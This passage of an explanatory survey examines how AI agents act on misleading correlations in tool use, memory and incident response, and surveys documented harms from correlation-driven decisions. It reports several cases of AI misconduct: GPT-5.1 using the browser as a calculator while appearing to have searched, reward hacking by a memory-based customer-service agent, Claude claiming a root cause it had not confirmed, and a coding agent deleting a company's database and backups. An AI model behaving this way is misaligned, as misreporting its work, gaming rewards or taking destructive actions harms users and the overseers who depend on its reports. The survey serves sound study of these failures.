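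Gui and Ji's remedy replaces the events in each question with randomly chosen letters, so no name can predict the answer. Breaking the correlation in the training data also worked for tool use. Yang and colleagues used the answer-format instruction as a tag and varied the share of tagged questions that were factual. With shares of 100%, 90% and 80%, the tag raised searches on the harder maths set by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 50% it was 2.1 points. With one run per share, the exact threshold is uncertain, but putting the tag on both kinds of question clearly weakened its effect on searches.

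### Paying for necessary calls only

A model can call a tool for the wrong reason without anyone noticing, because the call often does no harm. With the web-index line, the model searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems but still answered 83.0% correctly, compared with 84.4% without the line. Rewarding correct answers in training would therefore do almost nothing to discourage such searches. An unneeded restart would do more harm than an unneeded search, but the experiment included no such action.

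Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the reward. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, acts as a judge. It receives the question, the tool and the text sent to the tool, and decides whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. If n is the number of calls it considers unnecessary, the total reward is

r_total = r_task − 0.5 · n

where r_task is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer after one unnecessary search thus earns 0.5. After three such searches it earns −0.5, which is less than a wrong answer without any tool.

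With this tool-necessity reward, the search rate on maths problems fell to at most 0.3%, with or without a tag, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But Yang and colleagues report these results only for maths problems, where not searching is always right. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well, so the results don't show whether this agent still searched when a factual question required it.

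The penalty also depends on a judge that can identify when the tool is useful. A language model can easily identify that arithmetic doesn't require a web search. To penalize unnecessary restarts in the same way, it would have to identify which incidents a restart helps with, and it can't do that from the restart log if severity is missing.

A fault in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 shows that training can teach a model to make pointless tool calls without any planted tag. The forum user Jayjader quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributes the fault to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. According to the same passage, this accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour in use. Unlike in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the reward itself favoured the tool call, so the model needed no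 cue in the question. OpenAI has since tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for a behaviour it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

### Misleading patterns in an agent's memory

Agents can also pick up misleading cues from memory, without further training. In many agents, a program stores a record of each task. Before the next task, it retrieves the records that look most relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. According to *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a misleading pattern does more damage in memory than in a single conversation because it remains available for every later task, and because once the agent has acted on it, the record of that action can become further evidence for it.

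The paper covers three kinds of pattern and illustrates confounding with a household robot that has to heat some food. The task category, "heat and place", is both why the robot retrieves memories that mention a microwave and why it should go to the microwave. The robot may then learn to go there whenever a retrieved memory mentions one, even if the current task is to cool a tomato. The memory contains the confounder, the task category, so the robot could in principle account for it.

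Sometimes the confounder is missing from memory. For instance, well-designed agents may tend both to search a room in a spiral and to succeed. If the records don't include how good each agent was, an agent that reads them may conclude that searching in a spiral leads to success.

Selection can also create a pattern if the memory prioritises certain records. In the paper's example, a run can be short because the agent cools the tomato correctly or because it happens to find the tomato in a convenient place. A memory that prioritises short runs can make the place look like a cause of success. Keeping only successes, as many memories do, is just as risky. If an agent stored only the recoveries from the restart example, it would have 350 records with a restart and 250 without, but none of the 150 incidents in which a restart failed.

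To build a benchmark, the researchers took recorded runs from four sets of tasks: household chores, school science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They used a statistical procedure and the known rules of each environment to draw a causal graph, then looked for pairs of variables that correlate although neither causes the other. In the household tasks, for example, going to the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success, which fell to 0.03 after controlling for task type. The researchers found 21,972 such pairs and wrote the patterns into the agents' memories.

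They tested three language models with four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 represent each record as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the records whose embeddings are closest to that of the current task. G-Memory and AriGraph store records as a network and retrieve them by following its links. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the results on household tasks were as follows:

| Memory | Accuracy without planted patterns | Followed pattern: recorded confounder | Followed pattern: missing confounder | Followed pattern: selection |
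|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system raised both accuracy and reliance on misleading patterns. The paper attributes this to how the systems judge relevance: they do it by association, so whatever helps them find useful records also helps them find misleading ones. However, higher accuracy did not always come with more reliance on misleading patterns. A-Mem followed fewer of them than Mem0 and G-Memory and was also more accurate on these tasks.

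The comparison with agents that have no memory exaggerates the danger because the researchers planted the patterns only in memory, so agents without memory had nothing to mislead them. The paper's claim that missing confounders are the dominant weakness fits its results for Llama 4 better than those for Qwen. With Llama 4, missing confounders caused the highest rates on every task set except the conversations. With Qwen, they did so in only 8 of the 16 combinations of memory system and task set, and selection was the bigger problem for all four memory systems in online shopping.

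The published percentages combine test questions about actions, such as whether the agent should keep exploring in a spiral, with some that aren't about actions. One of the latter is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent visited the fridge first. The test counts "yes" as a sign of misleading memory, but if fridge visits and success really do go together, "yes" can be a reasonable forecast for someone who doesn't know the task type.

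### How CAMEL adjusts memories

The paper's remedy, CAMEL, changes how an agent stores and ranks memories without retraining the model. It assumes that the embedding h of a record is roughly the sum of a part that reflects the record's own content and a part that reflects the situation in which the agent wrote it. Records from the same step of a task, such as several observations made at the fridge, share the second part. When the agent writes a record, CAMEL subtracts the average embedding μ of the records already written in that step:

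h′ = h − μ

Two records then no longer count as similar just because the agent wrote both at the fridge. CAMEL also stores every record that isn't a duplicate, so storage no longer depends on whether the agent succeeded.

Some influences change from step to step, and CAMEL deals with these when the agent retrieves memories. It looks for directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of embeddings along which records differ more between steps than within them. It treats these directions as context rather than content, and gives each retrieved record m an instability score:

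σ(m) = median of |v₁ · h′_m|, |v₂ · h′_m|, …

A high score means that small changes along these directions would strongly affect how relevant the record appears. CAMEL puts the records with the lowest scores first. It doesn't remove any, so a misleading record still reaches the model, but lower in the list.

CAMEL subtracts an average that starts at zero in each step, so it stores the first record of every step unchanged. An attacker can exploit the method's reliance on averages by rewording a misleading pattern and placing one version in each step. When the researchers tried such attacks, accuracy fell but stayed above that of an agent without memory. They also acknowledge that CAMEL helps less when a memory has few records, when a single step mixes several situations, or when a hidden cause affects the records only in many small ways. For example, a seller's marketing budget can shape a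 product description through dozens of small wording choices.

A more fundamental problem is that the right action sometimes depends on a record's context. For example, it depends on whether the robot is holding a hot or a cold tomato, which changes between steps. CAMEL finds its directions without using outcomes or experiments, so it can't distinguish relevant context from misleading context. The graph search for cloned policies described earlier needed trial runs or an expert to make that distinction.

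CAMEL's reported gains are large but too uniform to take at face value. With Llama 4 and A-Mem on household tasks, it raised accuracy from 58.4% to 66.0% and cut reliance on patterns with a recorded confounder from 31.7% to 12.7%. With Qwen and Mistral, accuracy rises by exactly 7.6 points in all 32 combinations of memory system and task set, and reliance on the three kinds of pattern always falls by 19.0, 19.3 and 18.4 points. Separate experiments on tasks as different as shopping and housework, with results that vary by several points between runs, would not normally match to the first decimal place. Unless someone explains or reproduces these figures, they are poor evidence of how well CAMEL works, and the paper's other figures call for caution too.

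### Other evidence that memory can mislead

A separate, smaller study supports the basic finding. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model memories containing six film reviews each, and marked every positive review with an exclamation mark in brackets. They then showed the model negative reviews with the same mark, which a misled model would call positive.

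The model's confidence in its answers was no better than chance at detecting misled answers, with an AUC of 0.499. Tran and colleagues' own method, FAME, uses the model's internal activations before it answers. It compares the activations for a question from memory with those for an altered question, such as a negative review with the mark. If the activations don't shift towards "negative" as they should, the memory is probably misleading the model. FAME's AUC was 0.922 in this test and between 0.716 and 0.861 on more realistic maths, coding and reasoning questions. The method requires access to the model's activations, and someone has to suspect a cue before writing the altered questions.

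Tran and colleagues also found that a larger memory can lead to more mistakes. In one maths test, the word "younger" appeared in stored examples that required addition, and the model added when a new question required subtraction. The more such examples it retrieved, the more often it made this mistake. Larger memories also helped the model stick to correct information, such as which version of a software library to use, so the effect depends on whether the memory is right.

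The researchers planted the cues in these tests, just as Yang and colleagues planted their tags. Such experiments show that an agent can follow a misleading cue, but not how often real records contain one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tests an agent under conditions closer to normal use. A language model plays a customer-service agent, and other models play the customers and score its replies. The scores and comments go into the agent's memory and influence how it treats the next customer. Over time, the researchers saw reward hacking, which means raising the score without serving its purpose.

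*ANCHOR* (2026) describes how an agent can extract rules of thumb from past cases associated with success or customer satisfaction, then reuse them as shortcuts. In an example from *MemEvoBench* (2026), an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then refunds customers who signed for their goods. These refunds may well cause satisfaction, but the agent wrongly treats satisfaction as the shop's only aim and ignores that the earlier refunds were justified because the parcels were lost.

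Mistakes in memory can also spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when researchers added errors to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped sharply within 500 runs, even though nothing new entered the memory. If the agent also stores its own runs, each error can influence a later run and be stored again in that run's record.

Deleting the original error from an agent's memory may not stop the agent from repeating it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which an agent derives a faulty rule from experience, acts on it, and then derives the rule again from the results. The paper proposes a memory design called Anti-Persistence, which stores only the agent's actions and their results, and generates new guidance from them for each task. Agents with this design succeeded more often on new tasks than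 agents with the other designs tested, and had the lowest average model-call cost. Anti-Persistence keeps old conclusions from influencing new ones, but misleading records can still produce faulty guidance.

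## How often do incident-response agents name the wrong cause?

A large cloud service consists of many programs that call one another. When one fails, the programs that depend on it often fail too, and monitoring tools raise alerts for all of them. Engineers on call then have to find the fault that started the failure, a task called root cause analysis. They look at error messages, measurements such as processor load, and traces, which record a request's path from program to program. Several companies now use or sell language-model agents for this work.

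Most of what an agent sees during a failure correlates with the fault but didn't cause it. Suppose an online shop's checkout, order and refund programs share a database. If the database stops accepting changes, all three programs report errors, while the database may look healthy. An agent that blames the program with the most errors will name one of the three instead of the database.

Recent software changes cause many failures, so suspecting them is reasonable. But if a company makes ten changes an hour at random times, more than 99% of half-hour periods contain at least one, so nearly every incident happens soon after a change, whatever its cause. Heavy load is also ambiguous evidence, because it can cause errors but can also result from them when programs and users retry failed requests.

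A wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong action. Restarting a checkout program won't repair a faulty database, and rolling back an unrelated change removes a working feature and wastes time. If the fault happens to clear soon after the rollback, the record will show a successful repair, and an agent that consults it later may roll back another unrelated change.

### A broken cache that looked like a capacity problem

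Alex Palcuie is a reliability engineer at Anthropic who helps keep the language model Claude running and uses Claude to investigate its own outages. He gave a clear example in his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at the QCon London conference in March 2026.

A language model's servers store intermediate results in a key-value cache so that they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token (a word or part of a word). If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning, which takes a lot of unplanned computing power.

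In Palcuie's graphs of such incidents, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Whenever he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had increased and the service needed more servers. But the lost cache had caused both the extra requests and the errors. More servers might have absorbed some of the extra work but would not have fixed the cache.

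Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. He says that adding the explanation to its standing instructions fixes this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in other situations. He also worries that a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation. Palcuie has no commercial reason to exaggerate the faults of his employer's product, which makes his account more credible. But he doesn't say which version of Claude made the mistake or how often its diagnoses are right.

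Palcuie also describes some impressive successes. On New Year's Eve, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail, and Claude traced the errors to a bug in the image-processing code. That code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked for why the errors had started that night. It found about 200 accounts that were each sending exactly 22 images, then about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed an ordinary bug report instead.

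In the fraud case, each new query narrowed the possible explanations. The graph of requests and errors fits both a surge in demand and a lost cache, so an agent has to know how the service works, or check the cache, to tell them apart. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence but doesn't trust it to interpret that evidence.

### What 48,000 simulated diagnoses found

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six open models do this second step. The researchers chose models that a company could run on its own machines, ranging from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. They did 48,000 runs using 300 faults from two test applications, MicroSS and the demonstration shop Online Boutique.

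In each run, a model received the alerts that a single fault had triggered and could consult a map of how the application's components depend on one another. It then listed three possible causes in order of likelihood, each with a component and a type of fault. The best results of any model were as follows:

| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| First answer names the right component | 36% | 11% |
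| First answer names the right component and fault type | 31% | 3.5% |
| One of three answers names both | 36% | 8.8% |
| One of three random guesses names both | 6% | 0.4% |

Even the best model's first answer was wrong in 69% of runs on MicroSS and 96.5% on Online Boutique. Letting the models explore the map step by step instead of giving them everything at once did not reliably help, and it made the smallest models much worse.

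More evidence also sometimes made the diagnoses worse. Leaving out alerts based on traces raised the share of correct diagnoses by up to 7 percentage points. The researchers noticed that models given these alerts focused on which program had called which and overlooked other connections, such as programs running on the same machine.

Riddell and colleagues also sorted the models' reasoning mistakes into 16 kinds. Several are causal errors, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom, claiming a causal link that neither the alerts nor the map supports, or getting the order of events wrong. GPT-5 labelled the mistakes in 3,073 runs, and the researchers checked a sample of 30. The average run contained about five kinds of mistake.

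To see which mistakes predict a wrong diagnosis, the researchers compared p₁, the share of correct answers in runs with a given mistake, and p₀, the share in runs without it:

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

Four mistakes stood out: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after later evidence contradicted it. For each, the risk difference was below −0.15 and the relative risk was below 0.55. For example, a drop from 35% correct to 18% would meet both conditions.

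These figures are correlations. A difficult fault could make a model both repeat itself and answer wrongly, so preventing the repetition might not improve accuracy as much as the figures suggest. Such comparisons can mislead. For example, runs in which a model wrongly blamed the component reporting a symptom were more likely to contain a correct answer. The researchers explain that models had to list three causes and often made this mistake while filling the list, and a run counted as correct if any of the three was right.

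### Right answers without the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom to investigate. The researchers injected faults into OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket, a booking system made up of 41 services. Both ran on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. After confirming that a fault had taken effect, the researchers recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. Each agent chooses its own queries and receives the recorded responses, so every agent investigates the same incident.

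The benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault. A diagnosis counts as correct only if it names both the right component and the right fault type. Eleven models averaged 59% on OnlineBoutique and 49% on TrainTicket. The best scores were 78% on OnlineBoutique (GLM-5.1) and 68% on TrainTicket (GPT-5), so even these models failed to name the right cause in 22% and 32% of cases.

The benchmark's designers graded the types of fault by how directly the symptoms reveal them, and the models' scores varied greatly between the grades:

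| Model | OnlineBoutique: easy | Medium | Hard | TrainTicket: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 67% | 45% | 88% | 89% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91% | 73% | 58% | 73% | 56% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 92% | 72% | 57% | 80% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 87% | 46% | 44% | 79% | 63% | 29% |

Easy faults often produce an explicit error message. The hard faults on TrainTicket include network delays and overloaded processors. Every service can look healthy while the slowdown spreads from one to the next, so the agent has to distinguish the original fault from its effects.

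The 78% on OnlineBoutique is far above the 3.5% that Riddell and colleagues measured on the same application. Newer models probably explain part of the gap. But the faults were different, and the agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* could also look up configurations and source code.

For each case, Wang and colleagues listed the facts that an agent must observe to confirm the cause, allowing for different ways to find them. GPT-5 gave the right diagnosis without observing all of these facts in 33.1% of cases on OnlineBoutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket. These cases made up almost half of its correct answers on the first system and more than two-fifths on the second.

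The researchers read 100 such investigations by three models to check whether the agents had confirmed the cause in some other valid way. In 73, the agent stopped at an error message or event that usually accompanies the fault, without checking what had produced it. In another 22, it guessed from evidence that also fitted other causes. The remaining five contained a valid confirmation that was not on the list of facts.

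A diagnosis based on a familiar error message can be wrong when a new fault produces the same message. It may also be too vague to act on. In one TrainTicket case, the agent correctly reported that a service was using the wrong port to reach a database. It had tested the configured port, 34001, but never looked up the right one, 3306, which was needed to repair the fault.

The researchers found that some agents mistook the component with the most conspicuous alerts for the cause. On TrainTicket, the shared database was at fault, but agents blamed the services that reported database errors. Some agents also created misleading evidence. In one kind of failed check, the agent tests a connection on the wrong port, gets a real connection error and treats it as a symptom of the incident. This resembles the self-delusion described earlier, since the error comes from the agent's own choice of query.

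Giving three models records of successful past investigations with similar symptoms raised their average accuracy on OnlineBoutique from 70% to 79% but lowered it on TrainTicket from 58% to 56%. Similar symptoms can have different causes, and nobody knows which past case is relevant until they know the cause.

The software around the model affected evidence collection more than diagnosis. With GLM-5.1 and a limit of 50 queries, switching from a simple agent loop to the coding-agent program Codex raised the share of correct diagnoses from 81% to 86% on OnlineBoutique and from 55% to 67% on TrainTicket. The share of cases in which the agent collected all the evidence rose from 68% to 83% on OnlineBoutique and from 38% to 81% on TrainTicket.

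### Invented causes in incident reports

Real incidents are often messier than injected faults. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports published by engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the fix, and asked eight models to work out both from a short summary.

The researchers manually checked 375 predictions from GPT-4.1 and two open models. Only 99 (26.4%) named the right cause, and seven of those matched the engineers' explanation precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts, 73 contained faulty reasoning, and 103 fitted no specific category. In the remaining 16, the model declined to name a cause.

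Those 16 responses may have been the most sensible, because the models couldn't query the systems and a summary of symptoms often fits several causes. The models usually named a cause even when they had too little information to know it. An agent with access to monitoring data might not score as low.

A prediction that names the wrong cause can still score well on the standard automatic metrics, which measure how closely it resembles the engineers' text. In one incident, customers of Google's support service could not attach files to their requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model predicted a failure of the upload function, probably in "the backend service, API, or database". It scored well because the prediction and the engineers' text both mention users and file uploads.

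Tran and colleagues point out that incident explanations often have the form "A due to B", where A is what users experienced and B is the cause. A model can copy A from the summary and still score well when B is wrong. On BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, GPT-4.1's predictions averaged about 80 to 82 out of 100 on the five providers' reports, but only 34 of the model's 125 diagnoses were right in the hand check.

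The proposed fixes were right 25.9% of the time, about as often as the diagnoses. For the upload failure, Google's engineers disabled file attachments and reversed the configuration change. The model recommended identifying the root cause and implementing a fix, which was too vague for an engineer to act on. A more specific recommendation based on the wrong diagnosis might have led the engineer to try to repair a working database.

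None of the three studies tested the leading laboratories' late-2026 models, so their figures describe weaknesses of earlier models and can't provide a current error rate. The hand-checked results in *CloudIR-Bench* come from particularly old models, although its automatic tests included GPT-5.2.

### How companies use these agents

Company reports are more recent, but the companies have products to promote. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude became the first responder when the company's automated tests and software releases fail. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In the main example, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that they stopped when someone switched on a feature that morning, and said it would be safe to switch the feature off again. A person did so, and Claude confirmed three minutes later that the error rate was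 back to normal.

In this case the recent change was the cause, and reversing it was an easy way to find out. Palcuie also recommends trying a rollback when it is easy, then checking whether the errors stop. He warns that Claude tends to report that it has found the root cause when it has found three possible causes.

Anthropic mostly has Claude propose repairs as code changes, which the engineer on call reviews and releases. A separate agent can automatically expand or reverse the gradual release of a new feature. The article is also an advertisement for the product and a setup kit. It acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time, but gives no error rate or model version.

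Amazon's Kiro team, which makes a coding agent, uses its own product to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a language model's responses were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity, and the engineer on call then chose what to do.

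The agent can read monitoring data, code and tickets, and it has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. Reading makes up 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. The strongest available model leads each investigation. For difficult judgments, the agent consults models from three providers and collects more evidence when they disagree.

Somarouthu also describes an incident that looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. This pointed to uneven limits between the groups and led to the discovery of a bug in another system. The agent tested the capacity explanation, which Claude had failed to do in Palcuie's example. Both companies chose which cases to publish, so their examples show what agents can do but not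 how often they do it.

Other designs put fewer people between the diagnosis and the repair. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a pipeline in which one agent identifies the cause and writes a repair plan. Software then passes the plan to a second agent as instructions for changing the code, and a person approves the result before release. If the first agent identifies the wrong component, the second may write sound code to repair a fault that doesn't exist, so the reviewer has to question the diagnosis as well as the code.

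### Should agents be on call?

Boris Tane argues in a 2026 blog post, *On-Call is Now Theatre*, that agents should be the first to respond to every alert. They would investigate, fix what they can and wake a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already assembled. Tane expects most teams to reject the idea. He has founded a company to pursue it, so he would benefit if teams adopted it.

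Part of Palcuie's reason for the proposal is that being on call, he says, harms engineers' sleep, attention and relationships. He does not believe that agents can replace his team yet, but he would like them to handle routine repairs so that engineers can spend their time preventing whole classes of failure.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a response to Tane, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will probably resolve many incidents but worries about what happens when they can't. A system that controls many possible situations has to be complex itself, and the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to predict. Hochstein argues that unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes to the worst failures, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example.

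Tane assumes that an agent facing a problem beyond its abilities will call for help. Hochstein fears that it will attempt a repair, make the situation worse and try again. Hochstein predicts that by the time a person steps in, the original fault will be mixed up with the effects of the failed repairs, and the agent may still be making changes. Hochstein does not estimate how likely this is.

The disagreement depends largely on whether agents can recognise when they don't know the cause. The benchmarks give some support to Hochstein's side. GPT-5 often stopped investigating before it confirmed its diagnosis, and the models in *CloudIR-Bench* seldom declined to answer. Failing to revise a belief was also among the strongest predictors of error in the 48,000 simulated runs. But these studies graded only diagnoses, so they do not show how often an agent with permission to act would have made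 an incident worse. They also do not show whether current models are better at asking for help.

Even successful agents could make rare failures harder to handle. Palcuie worries that experienced engineers will lose their skills and that new ones will never learn from the easier incidents. Google's *AI in SRE* argues instead that trying to preserve manual repair skills is counterproductive once AI does the routine work, and that engineers should design the limits agents operate within and oversee them. In Hochstein's scenario, though, somebody would still have to repair the service by hand.

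## What harm has been documented when live systems acted on correlations?

To show that a live system did harm by acting on a misleading pattern, one needs evidence that the pattern was in the data, that a person or program chose an action because of it, and that the action caused harm. Evidence of harm has to come from a trial or an investigation, and it is the hardest to get because a company that acts on every case it flags has nothing to compare the results with. The best-documented cases come from businesses that ran randomised experiments, and people made most of the important decisions in those cases.

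### A phone call that drove customers away

Several studies have found that phone customers who overspend on their plans are more likely to leave, so some companies recommend better plans to them in the hope of keeping them. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) describes a test of this practice at a South American mobile phone company whose managers hoped to reduce churn, the share of customers who leave.

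Customers of this company bought a fixed amount of credit each month, which came with a bonus. If they ran out, they paid for further use without a bonus, so heavy users could save money by choosing a plan with more credit. The researchers identified 64,147 customers who would have saved this way and randomly assigned 54,089 of them to receive a phone call. The caller recommended one of the two largest plans and offered anyone who switched $15 of extra credit a month for the next three months. The other 10,058 customers received no call.

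Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers assigned to a call left, compared with 6.4% of the others. About 1,900 customers therefore left because of the campaign. Mostly because of these departures, average monthly revenue per customer fell by $3.60 more in the group assigned to a call, or about $195,000 a month across that group.

The experiment measured the effect of the call, which was the action available to the company. Only 1.5% of the called customers accepted the offer, so the campaign changed few people's plans. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if overspenders were on the right plan, and overspending may well be a real cause of churn. But even the pattern behind the campaign was weak among the customers it targeted. In the group that received no call, the share who left was 6.4% both for customers who overspent by more than 60 dollars a month and for those who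 overspent by less.

Ascarza and colleagues propose that the call broke customers' habit of staying put and drew their attention to how much they had been spending. Customers who declined the offer were still more likely than uncalled customers to change plans on their own (8.2% against 6.5%), which supports the first explanation. The researchers couldn't tell whether the customers who left had joined a competitor.

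An analyst could easily have called the campaign a success by looking at the people who accepted the offer:

| | Customers | Left within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Not called | 10,058 | 6.4% |
| Called, accepted the offer | 828 | 5.9% |
| Called, declined the offer | 53,261 | 10.1% |

Customers who accepted were less likely to leave than those who received no call, but they had selected themselves, since someone already planning to leave had little reason to sign up for a bigger plan.

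Without the uncalled group, managers could also have easily attributed the damage to normal customer turnover. Mobile companies worldwide lose about 15% to 30% of their customers a year, or roughly 4% to 8% in three months. A 10% loss is only a little higher, and managers would have expected overspenders to leave more often anyway.

The call raised churn by 4.8 percentage points among customers whose spending varied a lot from month to month, and by 2.7 points among those with steadier spending. Variable spending also predicts churn, so an agent that used a churn forecast to decide whom to call would have tended to pick the customers whom the call was most likely to drive away. In this case, managers chose the campaign and fixed criteria determined who was eligible, so no learning system made the decision.

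### Ads that got the credit for sales

Companies that advertise on search engines can record which clicks on their ads were followed by a purchase. Purchase intent is a confounder, because people who already want to buy something are more likely both to click on an ad for it and to buy it. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) ran large field experiments at eBay for *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* to measure how many purchases the ads caused.

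Suppose 1,000 people click on an ad and 100 of them buy something. The log records 100 sales from the ad. If 95 of the buyers would have bought anyway through the ordinary search result below the ad, the ad produced only five sales.

In the experiments, returns from paid search were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. Ads on searches that included the company's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. Ads on other searches influenced new and infrequent users. But most of the money was spent on frequent users whose purchases the ads did not affect, so the average return was negative.

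eBay's software managed the bids on individual keywords, while people decided how to judge whether the spending paid off. An automatic bidder that learned from the logs alone would tend to spend the most on people who were about to buy anyway. The result for brand keywords may not carry over to a little-known shop, since eBay's customers could find its site without an ad.

### Newer retention experiments

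A more recent case is less clear. *Segment Discovery* (Li, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that sells services and uses a model to predict how likely each customer is to stay. The company selected customers with scores below 0.391 for messages promoting additional services. People had chosen this cut-off from historical data. This is selection by baseline risk, which Liu and colleagues contrast with selection by expected benefit.

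The researchers, most of them at Amazon, then sent messages to a random selection of customers. They divided all the customers into 100 groups by score and calculated the message's effect, known as uplift, in each group b:

uplift_b = P(stayed | message, b) − P(stayed | no message, b)

Uplift was close to zero for scores above 0.6 and tended to be negative for low scores, so the messages seemed to drive away some of the customers they were meant to keep.

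However, the same paper's estimates for whole policies suggest that the old policy kept more customers than messaging nobody would have. The researchers designed a new policy that messages only the 6.5% of customers expected to respond well. They estimate that it would raise the retention rate by 3.9% compared with messaging nobody and by 2.35% compared with the old policy, so the old policy's implied advantage over messaging nobody is about 1.5%. A second estimation method puts that advantage at about 0.7%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with negative uplift among low scorers, the only customers the old policy messaged. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the cut-off, but it doesn't establish that the old policy did harm overall.

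*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) reports a retention case with the same cut-off and the same gains over the alternatives, so it doesn't count as a separate case. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an online experiment with recommendations designed to keep users on a job-matching platform. Users' odds of leaving were about 4% lower with the new recommendations, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also found no sign of harm to the companies on the platform, so it isn't a case of documented harm.

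*The Amenability Framework* (2025) argues that ordinary predictive models can be good at choosing whom to target, because they can rank people by how much an action will affect them even without estimating that effect. In retail, for example, direct marketing often has the most positive effect on customers who already spend a lot. Retention is harder because discounts and rewards often appeal most to customers who would have stayed anyway. The churn and eBay experiments show that serious mistakes happen, but two cases are too few to tell how often companies make them.

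### The pneumonia model that nobody used

The pneumonia case is a near miss. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one of the systems learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

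The rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death matched the data. These patients usually went straight into intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home without that care.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it but couldn't inspect the networks for similar patterns, such as a low predicted risk for pregnant women who had received extra care. They therefore chose to use logistic regression on patients instead. It had also linked asthma to lower risk, but anyone could see that weight and change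 it.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. The model adds up risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, as well as to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

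An expert can delete the asthma score from the model or replace it with a higher one. If it is deleted, asthma no longer affects the predicted risk, although asthma patients are at much higher risk if they don't go to hospital. To choose the right replacement, the expert would need to know how many asthma patients would die at home, which can't be learned from the data because nearly all of them received intensive care.

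This case lacks two of the three kinds of evidence, because no hospital acted on the networks' predictions and no trial measured what would have happened to asthma patients at home. The explanation is convincing and rests on medical knowledge and on how hospitals treated these patients. People found the problem only because one of the systems happened to produce rules they could read.

Two examples from earlier sections also don't document harm from a live system. Palcuie doesn't report that anyone added servers because of Claude's capacity diagnosis, and the studies of the AI Clinician didn't test whether its doses save lives.

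### Why deleted databases rarely count

Coding agents have done a lot of documented damage, usually for reasons other than acting on misleading correlations. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion also wiped the backups and caused a 30-hour outage.

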